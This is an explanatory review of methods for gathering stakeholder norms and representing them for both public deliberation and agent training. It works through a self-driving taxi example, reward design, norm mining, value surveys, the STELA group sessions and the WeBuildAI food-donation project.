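# Collecting and representing stakeholder norms for both deliberation and agent training

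## What do deliberation and training each need from a norm?

An artificial agent is a computer system that perceives its surroundings and acts in them to reach a goal. An agent that works among people encounters their norms, the standards for what an agent must, may or must not do in given circumstances. People who hold a norm may want to discuss, object to and change it. Engineers need to turn the same norm into feedback the agent can learn from, but few ways of writing a norm down suit both purposes.

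*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Luxembourg, works through the example of a self-driving taxi that may not stop on the road. The taxi company wants an exception (a circumstance in which the rule does not bind) for picking up passengers, but accepts that it lapses when the taxi is off duty. The police want the exception withdrawn when there is parking nearby or the taxi is on a high-speed road. Even this small example has a rule, an exception and three conditions that bring the rule back.

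### Norms and the people who hold them

A stakeholder is a person or body that uses, runs or regulates the agent, or is affected by it. *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems* (Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2020) bases the term on having an interest in the system rather than power over it. When a hospital transfers a patient, the nurse and the doctor make the decisions and the patient generally does not, but the patient is still a stakeholder. By that test, the taxi's stakeholders include the cyclist who has to swerve around it, although Alcaraz's example includes only the company and the police.

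The ban on stopping is a regulative norm, which obliges, permits or forbids something. Constitutive norms define what counts as what. In Alcaraz's example, taking an item from a shop and leaving without paying counts as stealing it, unless the person is the shop's manager. The taxi case needs constitutive norms too, because sensors don't report "parking nearby". Alcaraz defines it as a car park within 40 metres with at least ten free spaces. The company and the police could agree on every regulative norm in the taxi case and still disagree about those two numbers.

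What people do also differs from what they think ought to be done. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* defines a norm as an instruction that enough members of a community follow and also demand that others follow. Putting milk in coffee is a widespread preference rather than a norm, because people don't demand it of others as they do with queueing. This definition suits norms already in force, but stakeholders also propose norms that nobody follows yet. For those, it is more useful to take "norm" in the wider sense of a standard for what an agent must, may or must not do.

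The distinction matters because behaviour is much easier to record than demands. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes agents that identify norms by looking for collective behaviour that individual desires do not explain. That would separate the queue example from the milk example. It would work less well for prohibitions, since people who obey a prohibition usually leave nothing to observe, as *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* points out. Murukannaiah and colleagues prefer observation to surveys for learning what people value, arguing that answers to hypothetical moral questions predict real conduct badly. That may be right for values, but conduct is a doubtful test of norms, because a driver who speeds every morning can sincerely hold that nobody should. Alcaraz also cites a study in which people held humans and artificial agents to different moral standards,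 so footage of human taxi drivers would not settle what a driverless taxi ought to do.

### How an agent learns

In reinforcement learning, the method Alcaraz uses, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Training searches for a policy, a way of choosing actions, that earns the most reward over time. One standard algorithm, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s, and corrects it after every step:

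Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [R(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here R(s, a) is the reward just received, s′ is the state that follows, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. The discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards relative to immediate ones.

Alcaraz gives invented figures for a taxi in a city with a 50 km/h limit, with a customer at the roadside and a parking spot nearby. Stopping at once has an expected reward of 100. Driving to the parking spot has an expected reward of 40 at 30 km/h, 60 at 50 km/h and 80 at 70 km/h, because the reward falls as the customer waits longer. An agent that learns from this reward alone will stop on the road. A designer could subtract a penalty for each violation, but any penalty below 40 would still leave stopping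 as the best choice, and neither the company nor the police specified how large the penalty should be. Alcaraz avoids choosing a penalty by counting violations separately and giving that count priority over the reward, which makes driving to the parking spot at 50 km/h the best action. He does this because, where rewards have no upper limit, some reward may always be large enough to outweigh a penalty.

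Language models first learn to produce text from very large collections of it, and usually acquire their standards of conduct in a second round of training. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes the most common procedure. Paid labellers compare possible answers, a separate reward model learns from these comparisons to predict a single score for each answer, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards answers that score well.

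The alternative is to start from a constitution, a written list of principles. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. A model drafts answers to harmful requests, a copy of the model criticises each draft using a randomly chosen principle, and the model revises the draft. Developers train a new model on the revisions. The new model then produces pairs of answers, and instead of labellers comparing them, a judge model picks the answer in each pair that better fits a randomly chosen principle.

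Whatever the method, the learner receives a training signal: a reward, a label, a preference or a count of violations. The signal need not include the reasons behind it.

### What deliberation needs

Deliberation is an exchange of views and reasons in which participants may change their minds or the norm. *Deciding how to respond* (2025) gives policymakers a framework for assessing an AI system through deliberation. Participants first agree on the steps of the process and the meaning of the central terms. They then judge, for areas such as health or work, whether the system clearly constrains people, clearly enables them or does some of both. The result is a log of the arguments and, where possible, a consensus. The framework explicitly does not aim to produce a number.

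A norm has to be not only short but also clear enough for people to discover that they disagree about it. Klingefjord and colleagues list statements that came out of one public exercise as shared values, including that the AI should be fun and that it should always do the right thing. These are easy to read, but two people who vote for the same statement may have quite different things in mind, and the wording gives no way to tell.

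Reasons also have to be visible. The police in the taxi example reject the company's exception only where the passenger could board somewhere else. A record showing just one vote for stopping and one against would hide how close the two positions are.

Participants also need provenance, the record of who put a norm or reason forward and on what grounds. He et al. compare written principles for AI with legislation. Lawmaking leaves documents that help courts interpret an unclear statute, though lawyers argue over their proper use. The usual procedure for writing an AI constitution leaves no such history. If a city later moves its car parks, someone will have to know why the parking condition exists before deciding whether to keep it.

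However, requiring full provenance can leave a deliberation with less to discuss. Alcaraz warns that a company may not want to reveal how its product works or what agreements it has made with others, and that stakeholders who must disclose all their arguments may choose to disclose very few.

Finally, deliberation needs norms that people can still object to and amend after the first meeting. People change their values as they meet new situations and notice things they had missed. Klingefjord and colleagues oppose averaging everyone's current views because doing so cuts off this learning.

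### What training needs

Training needs a verdict on any situation the agent may reach, including those no meeting considered. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) notes that bodies such as the OECD and UNESCO already provide a lot of general guidance, and argues that putting it into operation means applying it to individual cases. For the taxi, those cases include the nearby car park that is closed and the passenger who cannot walk to it.

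A norm's terms must also connect to things the agent can observe. The obvious approach is to break the norm into factual questions, answer each one, and compute the verdict. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether this matches the verdict people would have given. They wrote four simple codes, for office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments, each with three forbidden features. For each code, they took 2,000 images or text snippets and had 20 online workers label every item under each of two conditions. One group only said which features were present, and the researchers derived the violations by rule. The other group saw the code and said directly whether the item broke it.

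The derived verdicts were harsher. The share of violation verdicts was up to 8 percentage points higher for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points higher for meals and dogs. Telling the first group what the features were for did not remove the gap, and models trained on the factual labels found more violations than human judges did in all four settings. The codes were fictional and the judges would not have to live under them, so the size of the gap may not carry over to traffic rules. Still, replacing "parking nearby" with a distance and a count of spaces may yield a stricter norm than people had in mind, and stakeholders should have the chance to say whether they want that.

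Evaluation also has to be fast. Alcaraz trained a simple version of the taxi on a ten-by-ten grid with three norms. Training took two million steps and about ten minutes on an ordinary processor, or more than 3,000 steps a second, with three norms to check at each step. No panel of stakeholders can work at that rate, so Alcaraz uses stakeholder models, which are computational substitutes for stakeholders' judgments.

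Finally, training needs a settled answer to conflicts between norms. A meeting can end with a disagreement unresolved, but a taxi has to do something even when every option, including standing still, breaks some norm. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* proposes using the strength of norms to resolve such conflicts. English terms for prohibition range from "frowned upon" to "forbidden", and in the paper's preliminary research people largely agreed on their order. An agent could then choose to break the weaker norm. This works as long as stakeholders agree on which norm is weaker, but in the taxi case that is nearly all they disagree about.

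### Where the two lists pull apart

Suppose the company and the police settle on "stop only when reasonable". Both can read it, defend it and propose changes to it. They may even agree on it quickly, because each side can sign an ambiguous text while keeping its preferred interpretation, a reason He and colleagues take from the study of legislation. But the wording doesn't determine how to score a taxi that has stopped 30 metres from a half-full car park. People usually say that such a norm can support discussion but not scoring.

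That claim is now too strong, because a language model acting as judge will return a verdict on "reasonable" if someone asks for one. But the model may not interpret a norm consistently. In an example from He and colleagues, a model may read a rule to minimise harm as covering only physical injury or as also covering emotional and reputational harm, and it may switch between the two readings unpredictably. The taxi would be scored on a meaning of "reasonable" that neither party had chosen and that might differ at the next stop.

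A trained reward function has the opposite fault. It scores every stop at once, but a police officer who wants to check the parking condition finds only numbers, with no written condition to read or delete. Alcaraz criticises methods that infer norms from behaviour and store them in a learnt reward, because they make it hard to verify what the agent has learnt and impossible to change where a norm applies when one of the parties changes its mind. Klingefjord and colleagues find that language models trained on comparisons are opaque in the same way, since it is hard to trace how one comparison influenced an answer.

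A norm can also fall between these extremes. Both an official and a program can apply the sentence "A taxi on duty may stop on the road to pick up a passenger unless a car park with ten free spaces lies within 40 metres", but it suits neither perfectly. The program would ignore a car park with nine free spaces, and the official would probably want to ask whether the taxi could still stop on the road for a passenger with a broken leg.

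### Two routes to the same question

In the summary chapter of the thesis, Alcaraz asks how to collect and represent norms so that they suit both deliberation among stakeholders and the training of an agent. In the introduction, Alcaraz asks more narrowly which way of gathering norms best supports the proposed system, and adds questions about learning exceptions and keeping them intelligible. The evidence in the thesis is also stronger for training than for deliberation. The agents did learn, but hand-written models stood in for the company and the police, and Alcaraz leaves to future work an in-depth study of how intelligible the results are.

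Research on participatory AI, which brings the public into decisions about how systems behave, has worked mostly on deliberation and left training open, while the other line of research has done the reverse. In 2020, Murukannaiah and colleagues discussed both how an agent can learn what its users value and how stakeholders can negotiate the specification of the whole system. In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) held deliberative discussions with four historically underrepresented groups in the United States to draw out norms for language models. Klingefjord and colleagues come closest to addressing both deliberation and training. They argue that values meant to guide a model must be understandable to people, clear enough to judge the model's behaviour by, and open to some form of reconciliation. They tried their method with 500 Americans and left the training of a model to later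 work.

### Seven criteria

The needs of deliberation and training yield seven criteria for comparing representations, the forms in which people record norms. They overlap with a list by Klingefjord and colleagues, who want the values that steer a model to be fine-grained, generalisable, auditable, legitimate and hard to manipulate, and to improve as more people contribute. The last three depend largely on who takes part and under what procedure, so they help less in choosing between a sentence, a formula and an argument graph (a set of arguments with arrows showing which attack which). Settling conflicts is likewise mainly a matter of aggregation, the procedure that turns several views into one decision, though a representation can store the decision once stakeholders reach it.

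| Criterion | Test | In the taxi's case |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligibility | Can a stakeholder without technical training read the norm and say whether it is right? | A police officer can find the parking condition and check it. |
| Reasons | Does the record show why the norm or exception holds? | The company's grounds for roadside pick-ups stand next to the exception. |
| Exceptions | Can the form hold a condition that lifts the norm, and another that restores it? | Picking up a passenger lifts the ban; nearby parking restores it. |
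| Provenance | Can a reader tell who put each part forward, and on what grounds? | The exception comes from the company, its limits near parking from the police. |
| Coverage | Does the norm give a verdict in situations that nobody discussed? | The nearest car park is closed for repairs. |
| Computability | Can a machine reach the verdict from what the agent observes, quickly enough for millions of steps? | Distance and free spaces are available to the taxi at every step. |
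| Ease of revision | Can stakeholders change one part without redoing the rest, and how much retraining follows? | The parties raise the distance from 40 metres to 100. |

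## How can norms be collected from the people affected?

The taxi company and the police already have worked-out norms, but most people affected by an agent have never written theirs down. To find out what cyclists, passengers and residents expect of a driverless taxi, a developer can watch how people behave, read what they have already written, question them individually or bring them together in groups.

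### Watching behaviour

Norm mining is the automatic search for norms in records of behaviour or in text. Alcaraz reviews about 35 methods, many of them designed for societies of software agents. Some methods search for explicit norms, such as laws, and others for unwritten ones, such as keeping quiet on public transport.

The simplest methods count how often a behaviour occurs and list it as a possible norm once the count passes a threshold, which somebody has to choose. Counting alone cannot distinguish a norm, such as queueing, from a common habit, such as putting milk in coffee.

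Bayesian methods ask how well a norm would explain what people do. Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues calculate the odds that a candidate norm is in force, as against there being no norm at all. Under Bayes' rule, each observation changes the odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(observation if the norm is in force) / P(observation if there is no norm)

Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of drivers collecting a passenger would stop on the road if there were a ban, and 30% if there were none. Each driver who parks elsewhere multiplies the odds of a ban by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36, so ten of them multiply the odds by about 21. One driver who stops on the road divides the odds by six. If the odds start even, they are about 3.5 to 1 in favour of a ban after all eleven drivers. The method can therefore infer a rule even when some people break it.

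However, a program can only test the candidate norms it has. Cranefield, in *A Bayesian approach to learning norms from observation in multi-agent systems*, describes a project that drew its candidates from a language the researchers had fixed in advance. If that language has no word for a cycle lane, the program will never propose a norm about one. A long list of candidates is risky too, because Bayesian inference can lead agents to learn "silly" norms, as Li, Petruchik and colleagues (2024) warn in *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare*. Their agents practised and verified norms in a healthcare setting as well as observing others. The agents then learned two clinical protocols from a list that also held 30 control norms, without coming to believe strongly in any invalid norm.

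Sanctions are more direct evidence, because someone who punishes a behaviour is demanding something of others. *Internal agent architecture for norm identification* (Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues) shows how an agent can infer the norm for using a park without being told it. Such methods look for the events that regularly come before a sanction. If visitors who drop litter are repeatedly told off, the agent infers that littering is banned.

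### Hidden prohibitions and private habits

When agents obey a prohibition, there are also no sanctions to learn from, so this kind of inference becomes difficult in systems where agents largely comply, as Cranefield and colleagues note. The Bayesian calculation is also less informative in these systems. In the example, ten drivers parking elsewhere was strong evidence of a ban only because 30% of drivers would have stopped there without one. If only 6% would have stopped, the same ten drivers multiply the odds of a ban by only about 1.1.

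Observers can also infer norms by reasoning about what people are trying to do. Cranefield and colleagues describe a method for finding states that agents avoid or always bring about. For example, if a taxi driver passes a waiting customer and parks around the corner, making the customer walk, a ban on stopping would explain the inefficient detour. The observer has to know the driver's goal, though, which is easier in a simulation than on a street. An agent could also learn by trial and error, such as by stopping a taxi in different places and seeing whether anyone objects, but Alcaraz points out that it would commit several violations before it found the norm.

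Private habits cause the opposite mistake. A driver who collects every passenger outside the same café may add hundreds of identical stops to the record, and a program that counts stops will mistake the habit for a norm. Counting drivers instead would help. Other methods compare one agent's behaviour with another's or ask other agents to confirm a candidate norm. Alcaraz considers separating personal from group norms an open problem when only one agent is available, as would be the case for a household assistant that sees a single user. He suggests that methods that can't separate the two may not suit his own system, because people have many personal norms as well as shared ones.

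Behavioural records are also ambiguous about exceptions. If drivers regularly stop outside a station and nobody fines them, the norm may have an exception there, or the police may not be enforcing it.

Much of the evidence for these methods comes from artificial societies. *Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database* (2020) notes that most earlier work inferred norms from simulations, such as littering in a park or traffic at an abstract junction. The paper instead uses a large database of events between countries. According to Alcaraz, a model with norms explained those events better than one with probabilities alone. That is encouraging, but explaining what governments do does not establish which standards they would defend.

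### Reading existing texts

People often argue about norms in writing, so norms can be collected from existing discussions. Avery, Savarimuthu and colleagues (2016), in *Externalization of software behavior by the mining of norms*, built a tool that extracts norms from bug reports, where a software community discusses faults and what it expects of a program. They wanted to make these expectations available to people who had missed the discussions.

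Alcaraz reviews the tool under the name Norms Miner and reports a recall of 0.74 and a precision of 0.73. Recall is the share of the real norms that a tool finds, and precision is the share of its findings that are real norms. If a set of reports held 100 norms, a tool with these scores would find 74 and also list about 27 passages that were not norms. A reader could strike out the false entries fairly quickly, but someone would have to go back to the reports to find the 26 missing norms.

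Many text-based methods rely on words such as "must" and "never", so they depend on the language of the text. *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) used such a method to detect rules in the rule files of software repositories. The detector matched only English patterns, so it recorded a file of rules written in Japanese as having no rules. The study covered four groups of repositories, and depending on the group, the detector found at least one rule in 74% to 91% of the repositories with rule files. In the 74% group, 39% of the repositories where it found no rules had files in a language other than English or in one that the software could not identify. A city that mined only English-language complaints about taxis would similarly miss the norms of residents who complain in other languages.

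Text mining can capture exceptions to norms if each norm's record has a field for them. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) presents RepoNorm, a system that collects a software project's norms for coding agents. It represents each norm as n = (r, s, c, e), where r is the behaviour, s the files it applies to, c the condition that activates the norm and e any exception. RepoNorm extracts a project's stated rules, infers unwritten conventions from its code, and checks both against the project's files. It stores the evidence for a norm separately from the norm's scope, so a test file can support a rule about the main program without limiting the rule to tests.

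In the taxi's case, r would be the ban on stopping, s the roads it covers, and e picking up passengers. The police's parking condition would have to go inside e, because the format has no separate place for a condition that cancels an exception. The evidence would show where a norm was found, but not necessarily who wanted it or why.

Texts contain reasons only when the writers stated them. They also overrepresent people who write. For example, a user who gives up on a program without filing a bug report leaves no text to collect.

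### Asking individuals

Asking people directly allows the researcher to choose both the topic and the respondents. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, set out a method for learning people's values, which they define as the abstract motivations behind opinions and actions. It has three steps:

1. Identification finds the values that matter in a given context. Standard lists of human values are too general for this, and experts usually draw them up without the people concerned.
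2. Estimation works out how each person ranks those values.
3. Aggregation combines the individual rankings into one or more rankings for the group.

Surveys tend to detach values from context, and actions leave the motive unclear, so Liscio and colleagues want to estimate values from people's actions together with the justifications they give. Context can reverse how someone ranks two values. Murukannaiah and colleagues give the example of a visually impaired man whose software shares pictures of his surroundings with friends when he travels. He ranks safety above privacy on those trips, but when a trusted friend travels with him, he doesn't need to give up his privacy. If he were asked only once which he preferred, a survey would record his general ranking and miss the exception.

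Liscio and colleagues also want software to help people reflect on their estimated value rankings. If someone's ranking differs sharply from the group's, the software would ask questions to find out whether the list of values is missing something, the software estimated the ranking wrongly, or the person disputes that the difference exists. The 2023 paper is a proposal and reports no experiment. Even an accurate ranking is not yet a norm, because two people who both put safety first can disagree about whether a taxi should stop on the road.

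### When choices and reasons conflict

A later study, *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024), tested part of the estimation step using a survey on energy policy from Súdwest-Fryslân, a municipality in the Netherlands. In spring 2020, 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six policies and could explain each choice in writing. Of these, 876 explained at least one choice.

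The researchers considered five values: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination. Their simplest method scores a value by adding up the points that a person gave to every policy linked to it:

U = VO × C

C lists the points a person gives each policy, VO is a table with a 1 where a value is relevant to a policy and a 0 elsewhere, and U holds the resulting scores. If someone gives the six policies 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points, cost-effectiveness scores 100, cooperation 80, nature 70, leadership 60 and self-determination 30. But the starting table links cost-effectiveness to all six policies, so it comes first or ties for first however the person divides the points.

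The better methods correct the table using people's explanations of their choices. Suppose this participant mentions only the landscape when explaining the 20 points for the fourth policy, large-scale generation in a few places. One method then stops counting those 20 points towards cost-effectiveness, which falls from 100 to 80. This assumes that people who choose by weighing their values will mention those values when they explain the choice.

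To test the methods, two evaluators read participants' choices and explanations and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. Where the evaluators agreed, a combination of methods using both choices and explanations matched their judgments 2.64 times as often as choices alone. Explanations alone did almost as well as the combination. This is good evidence that points without reasons can mislead, but the evaluators' judgments were a weak standard of comparison. They agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons both had judged (45%), and nobody asked the participants whether either evaluator was right.

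Liscio and colleagues then tested whether software could choose whom to question further. A Dutch language model learned to label the values in the explanations, with an F1 score of 0.64 (F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1). The software picked the people whose choices and explanations gave the most different value rankings, then simulated their answers by retrieving the correct labels from the existing data. This worked no better than picking people at random, and it tended to select those who had written little.

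A language model can also conduct the whole interview, as one did when Klingefjord and colleagues collected statements of value. This makes it practical to ask many people for their reasons, but the record depends on how the model interpreted them. Current models would probably label the Dutch explanations better than the one in this study, which dates from 2020. Even so, comparing a model's labels with those of outside annotators would not settle whether a record is faithful, because two informed readers often disagreed. Liscio and colleagues think consulting the participants would be the most effective check. An interviewer for the taxi could show a cyclist the norm it had recorded and ask for corrections before anyone trains an agent on it.

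### Convening groups

In a group, people also hear reasons they had not thought of. Bergman and colleagues ran the STELA discussions between December 2022 and March 2023 with 44 people in the United States: 12 women, 9 Latina/o/x, 11 African American and 12 Southeast Asian participants. Each community had two 90-minute video sessions, with different people in each.

The researchers asked experts on hateful speech to list themes that affected each community. They used these themes to generate conversations in which one chatbot tried to provoke another, and selected examples that were neither plainly harmless nor very offensive. Participants rated how appropriate the chatbot's replies were on a seven-point scale and gave their reasons. They then discussed the examples with a moderator and rated them again in private. In each community's first session, the researchers also asked participants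 which themes were missing, so that the second session could include them.

Two of the researchers turned the participants' comments into rules. For example, when a participant found a reply judgemental and mean, the researchers wrote that the chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user. They merged similar rules from different sessions into a final set of 38. Outside experts checked the wording against what the participants had said.

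The discussions produced detail that ratings would have missed, such as why a participant objected to an answer. In one example, a chatbot blamed the underrepresentation of African Americans in technology on unequal access to computers and the internet. A participant called the answer partly correct, but objected that it ignored the poorer services that states provide to black schools. Some of the rules also contain exceptions. Under one, the chatbot should not assume anything about a user's identity, preferences or intentions unless the user has stated it. Under another, it should give several perspectives on social and political issues, but say clearly when the facts strongly favour one side.

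Bergman and colleagues compared the result with three sets of rules developers had published for the chatbots Claude, Sparrow and Llama 2. They sorted the rules into ten categories, and a rule could belong to more than one. The table shows five of these categories, each as a percentage of all category labels in the set.

| Category | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Impartial | 21.3 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
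| Helpful | 19.1 | 4.9 | 16.7 | 6.7 |
| Humble | 12.8 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| Factual | 10.6 | 2.4 | 8.3 | 6.7 |
| Harmless | 10.6 | 30.5 | 37.5 | 73.3 |

Participants wanted answers that were balanced, gave sources and admitted uncertainty, while the developers concentrated more on preventing harm. Some of the developers' concerns, such as existential risk and obedience to humans, did not come up in the discussions. This may be partly because the researchers had chosen example conversations about bias and offensive speech, which gave participants little occasion to bring up the long-term dangers of AI. The percentages are also based on counts of rules and don't measure how important anyone thought each rule was.

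Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that STELA was only partly deliberative. Participants did not have to reach agreement, and the researchers wrote the rules. A similar process for the taxi could show why cyclists and passengers disagree about stopping, but it would not resolve the disagreement.

### Standards for people and for machines

Alcaraz cites a study in which people applied different moral standards to humans and machines. The exceptions people allow may differ too. Other road users may accept that a tired human driver needs to pull over, but they have no reason to make the same allowance for a driverless taxi.

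The STELA rules probably include an example of the difference. All four communities wanted the chatbot not to express personal opinions, preferences or beliefs. This rule emerged because participants were judging a chatbot. People rarely demand this of each other in conversation, so a program that mined human conversations would be unlikely to find it.

Murukannaiah and colleagues propose that an agent learn from what its user does, whether the user approves of the agent's actions, and whether other people sanction those actions. Approval and sanctions have the advantage of concerning the agent's own conduct rather than the user's, but they only become available once the agent is acting among people and perhaps doing harm. Showing people examples of machine behaviour in advance is safer, although they may judge a written example differently from a self-driving taxi that has just blocked their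 way.

### Who is invited

Bergman and colleagues recruited people because they belonged to particular communities, and this shaped the rules they found. Only the Latina/o/x participants asked the chatbot to avoid the term "illegal aliens", and only the African American participants asked it not to infer race from skin colour. Without those groups, the researchers would probably have missed these rules without realising it. The sample of 44 fluent English speakers, all in one country, was never meant to show how common a view is.

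*Chain of Alignment* (2024) describes two online dialogues with a representative sample of the US public about how a chatbot should handle sensitive subjects such as mental health. Participants submitted more than 1,000 statements about good outcomes to pursue, bad outcomes to avoid, and limits on how the chatbot should do either. As on the online platform Polis, participants voted on each other's statements, but not everyone voted on every statement. The researchers used software to predict the missing votes, then added up real and predicted votes by age, religion, political party and other characteristics.

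This method can show whether a statement appeals to many different groups, although part of the apparent support is estimated. It is less suited to finding norms that matter greatly to a few people. A group that makes up 1% of the population would have about ten people in a representative sample of 1,000. If those ten are the passengers who cannot walk from a car park, their objection could easily go unnoticed among the votes. A taxi developer would do better to recruit such passengers deliberately, then use a representative sample to find out how many others accept the exception they ask for.

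Selection matters in the other channels too. Some of the mining methods that Alcaraz reviews observe only a few agents, usually the most trusted. In the Dutch survey, 45 citizens helped draw up the six policies, and survey participants could divide their points only among those six. Taxi journey records include the drivers who use a road but not the cyclists who have stopped using it because of the taxis.

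### Which channels give reasons and exceptions?

| Channel | Verdicts | Reasons | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching behaviour | Many, at low cost | None directly | Only as patterns that might also be tolerated violations |
| Reading texts | Where the text states or implies a rule | Where the writer gave them | Where the writer gave them and the record has a place for them |
| Asking individuals | Ratings, points or rankings | From those willing to explain | If the questions describe concrete situations |
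| Convening groups | Few, from few people | Yes, with other people's replies | Yes, if the examples bring them out |

Groups are therefore the best source for deliberation, but eight STELA sessions produced only 38 rules, and training may need verdicts on millions of situations. Behavioural records come closer to that scale. Alcaraz proposes mining them for a norm, then using an algorithm called ARIA to look for exceptions to it in recorded decisions. For the taxi, this might show that drivers stop on the road less often when a car park is near. Someone would still have to ask the drivers whether they do this because they think they should or because the car park is easier.

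## Are ratings and choices enough?

A developer can collect people's judgments instead of writing norms down. People see two things an agent might do and choose the better one, or they rate a single action, and a model learns to predict their answers. The taxi company could show people pairs of short videos, one of a taxi stopping on the road and one of it driving on to a car park, and ask which they prefer. This is the easiest kind of record to train on, because the model can also score situations nobody has judged.

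### From choices to scores

Most methods assume that every option has a hidden score, and that people usually choose the option with the higher one. A standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two options, and e is about 2.718. Suppose the car park scores 1.5 and stopping on the road scores 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula predicts that people will choose the car park 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%, of the time. A difference of 3 would raise this to 95%, and equal scores would give 50%. The prediction depends only on the difference, so adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change it.

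Training infers the scores from the recorded choices. It starts with rough scores and adjusts them to make those choices as probable as possible. A common measure of error is −ln P, where P is the probability the model assigned to the choice the person made. In the example, the error is 0.31 if someone chooses the car park and 1.31 if they choose the road, so the less probable choice changes the scores more. For language models, the reward model predicts these scores.

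The scores do not show who disagreed. If 73 people out of 100 always prefer the car park and 27 always prefer the road, the scores are the same as if all 100 were undecided but leaned slightly towards the car park. WeBuildAI and jury learning, two projects that predate the current generation of chatbots, dealt with this by predicting each person's judgements separately.

### A model for each stakeholder

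For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh. Shops and canteens call it when they have surplus food, a dispatcher chooses an organisation to receive the food, and a volunteer drives it there. Each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations on a busy day, and 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the food. 412 Food Rescue wanted an algorithm that would spread donations more fairly, but sending food to needier areas could mean longer drives for volunteers.

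The researchers recruited 23 participants from among the staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations, and 15 of them completed every individual session. The work took a year and had five steps:

1. The researchers chose eight factors, mostly from earlier interviews with stakeholders. They included travel time, the poverty rate in the area, the size of the recipient organisation and how long ago it last received food.
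2. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of invented recipients and said which should get the donation. An algorithm learned a model from the answers.
3. Participants who wanted to go further wrote their own rules by giving points to each factor. They tried the rules on a few pairs and adjusted them. Thirteen participants then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their learned model.
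4. The researchers drew each participant's two models as graphs without saying which was which. They went through every test pair on which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant, who then chose the model that better represented their beliefs.
5. For each donation, every participant's model ranked all the possible recipients, and a vote combined the rankings.

The learned models used Thurstone–Mosteller, a relative of Bradley-Terry that assumes a different pattern of random variation in people's choices. A recipient's score is a weighted sum of its factors, and each participant has their own weights. Suppose, with invented figures on a scale from 0 to 1, that recipient A has a travel time of 0.2 and a poverty rate of 0.3, while B has 0.6 and 0.8. A volunteer who gives travel time a weight of −1 and poverty a weight of 1 scores A at 0.1 and B at 0.2, and so prefers B.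 A dispatcher who also gives poverty a weight of 1 but gives travel time −2 scores them at −0.1 and −0.4, and so prefers A. Comparing their weights shows that they agree about poverty and disagree about travel time.

For the 14 participants with results for both methods, the learned models matched their answers on 50 new comparisons 83% of the time on average, and the hand-written rules 78%. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues had earlier put the accuracy of the food-donation models at roughly 90% in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017). The learned models reached that level for half of the 14 participants, but one participant's model was right only 56% of the time, slightly better than chance. That participant's own rules were right 80% of the time, but without the fourth step nobody would have had a reason to replace the learned model.

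Ten of the 15 participants chose their learned model and five chose their rules. They did not always choose the more accurate option. One manager at a recipient organisation preferred his rules, which were right 76% of the time, to a learned model that was right 90% of the time. He thought policy should come from principles and did not trust his own case-by-case answers.

The vote used the Borda rule, under which a recipient earns more points the higher a model ranks it. Nearly all participants thought the staff should have the most influence, and their suggested weights averaged 46% for staff, 24% for recipient organisations, 19% for volunteers and 11% for donors. Because only three staff members took part, each had almost five times the influence of a volunteer. The dispatcher saw the top twelve recipients and each stakeholder group's average ranking of them, then made the final choice.

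Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm in a simulation using 1,760 past donations. The half of recipient organisations that received the fewest donations got about 20% of the total, up from 5% under the human dispatchers. The typical recipient was in a poorer area, and the median distance fell from 6.15 to 5.5 miles. The simulation included only some of the practical limits that dispatchers face.

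The people who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally know little about how the food reaches them, and that 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them instead.

### What the participants learned

Comparing pairs made some participants notice their own inconsistency. One volunteer had sometimes favoured larger organisations and sometimes smaller ones. While writing rules, the volunteer decided that size should not matter, then used new comparisons to test that view.

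The method also influenced the answers. When a staff member compared pairs, she thought about daily operations and prioritized travel time. When she wrote rules, she gave more weight to poverty and income. She chose the model learned from her comparisons as the more realistic one, although she liked the rules as a way to push herself beyond operational thinking. It is unclear which of the two represents her norm, because the comparisons predict what she would do as a dispatcher, but the rules may be closer to what she thinks a dispatcher ought to do.

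Participants learned about each other when the researchers showed them the average model for each group. Eight were reassured that others shared their basic principles, such as favouring poorer areas. Staff discovered that some of them prioritised medium-sized organisations and others large ones. One staff member had assumed that volunteers cared mostly about short drives. When she saw that their models varied, she wondered whether she had been hearing only from the volunteers who complained.

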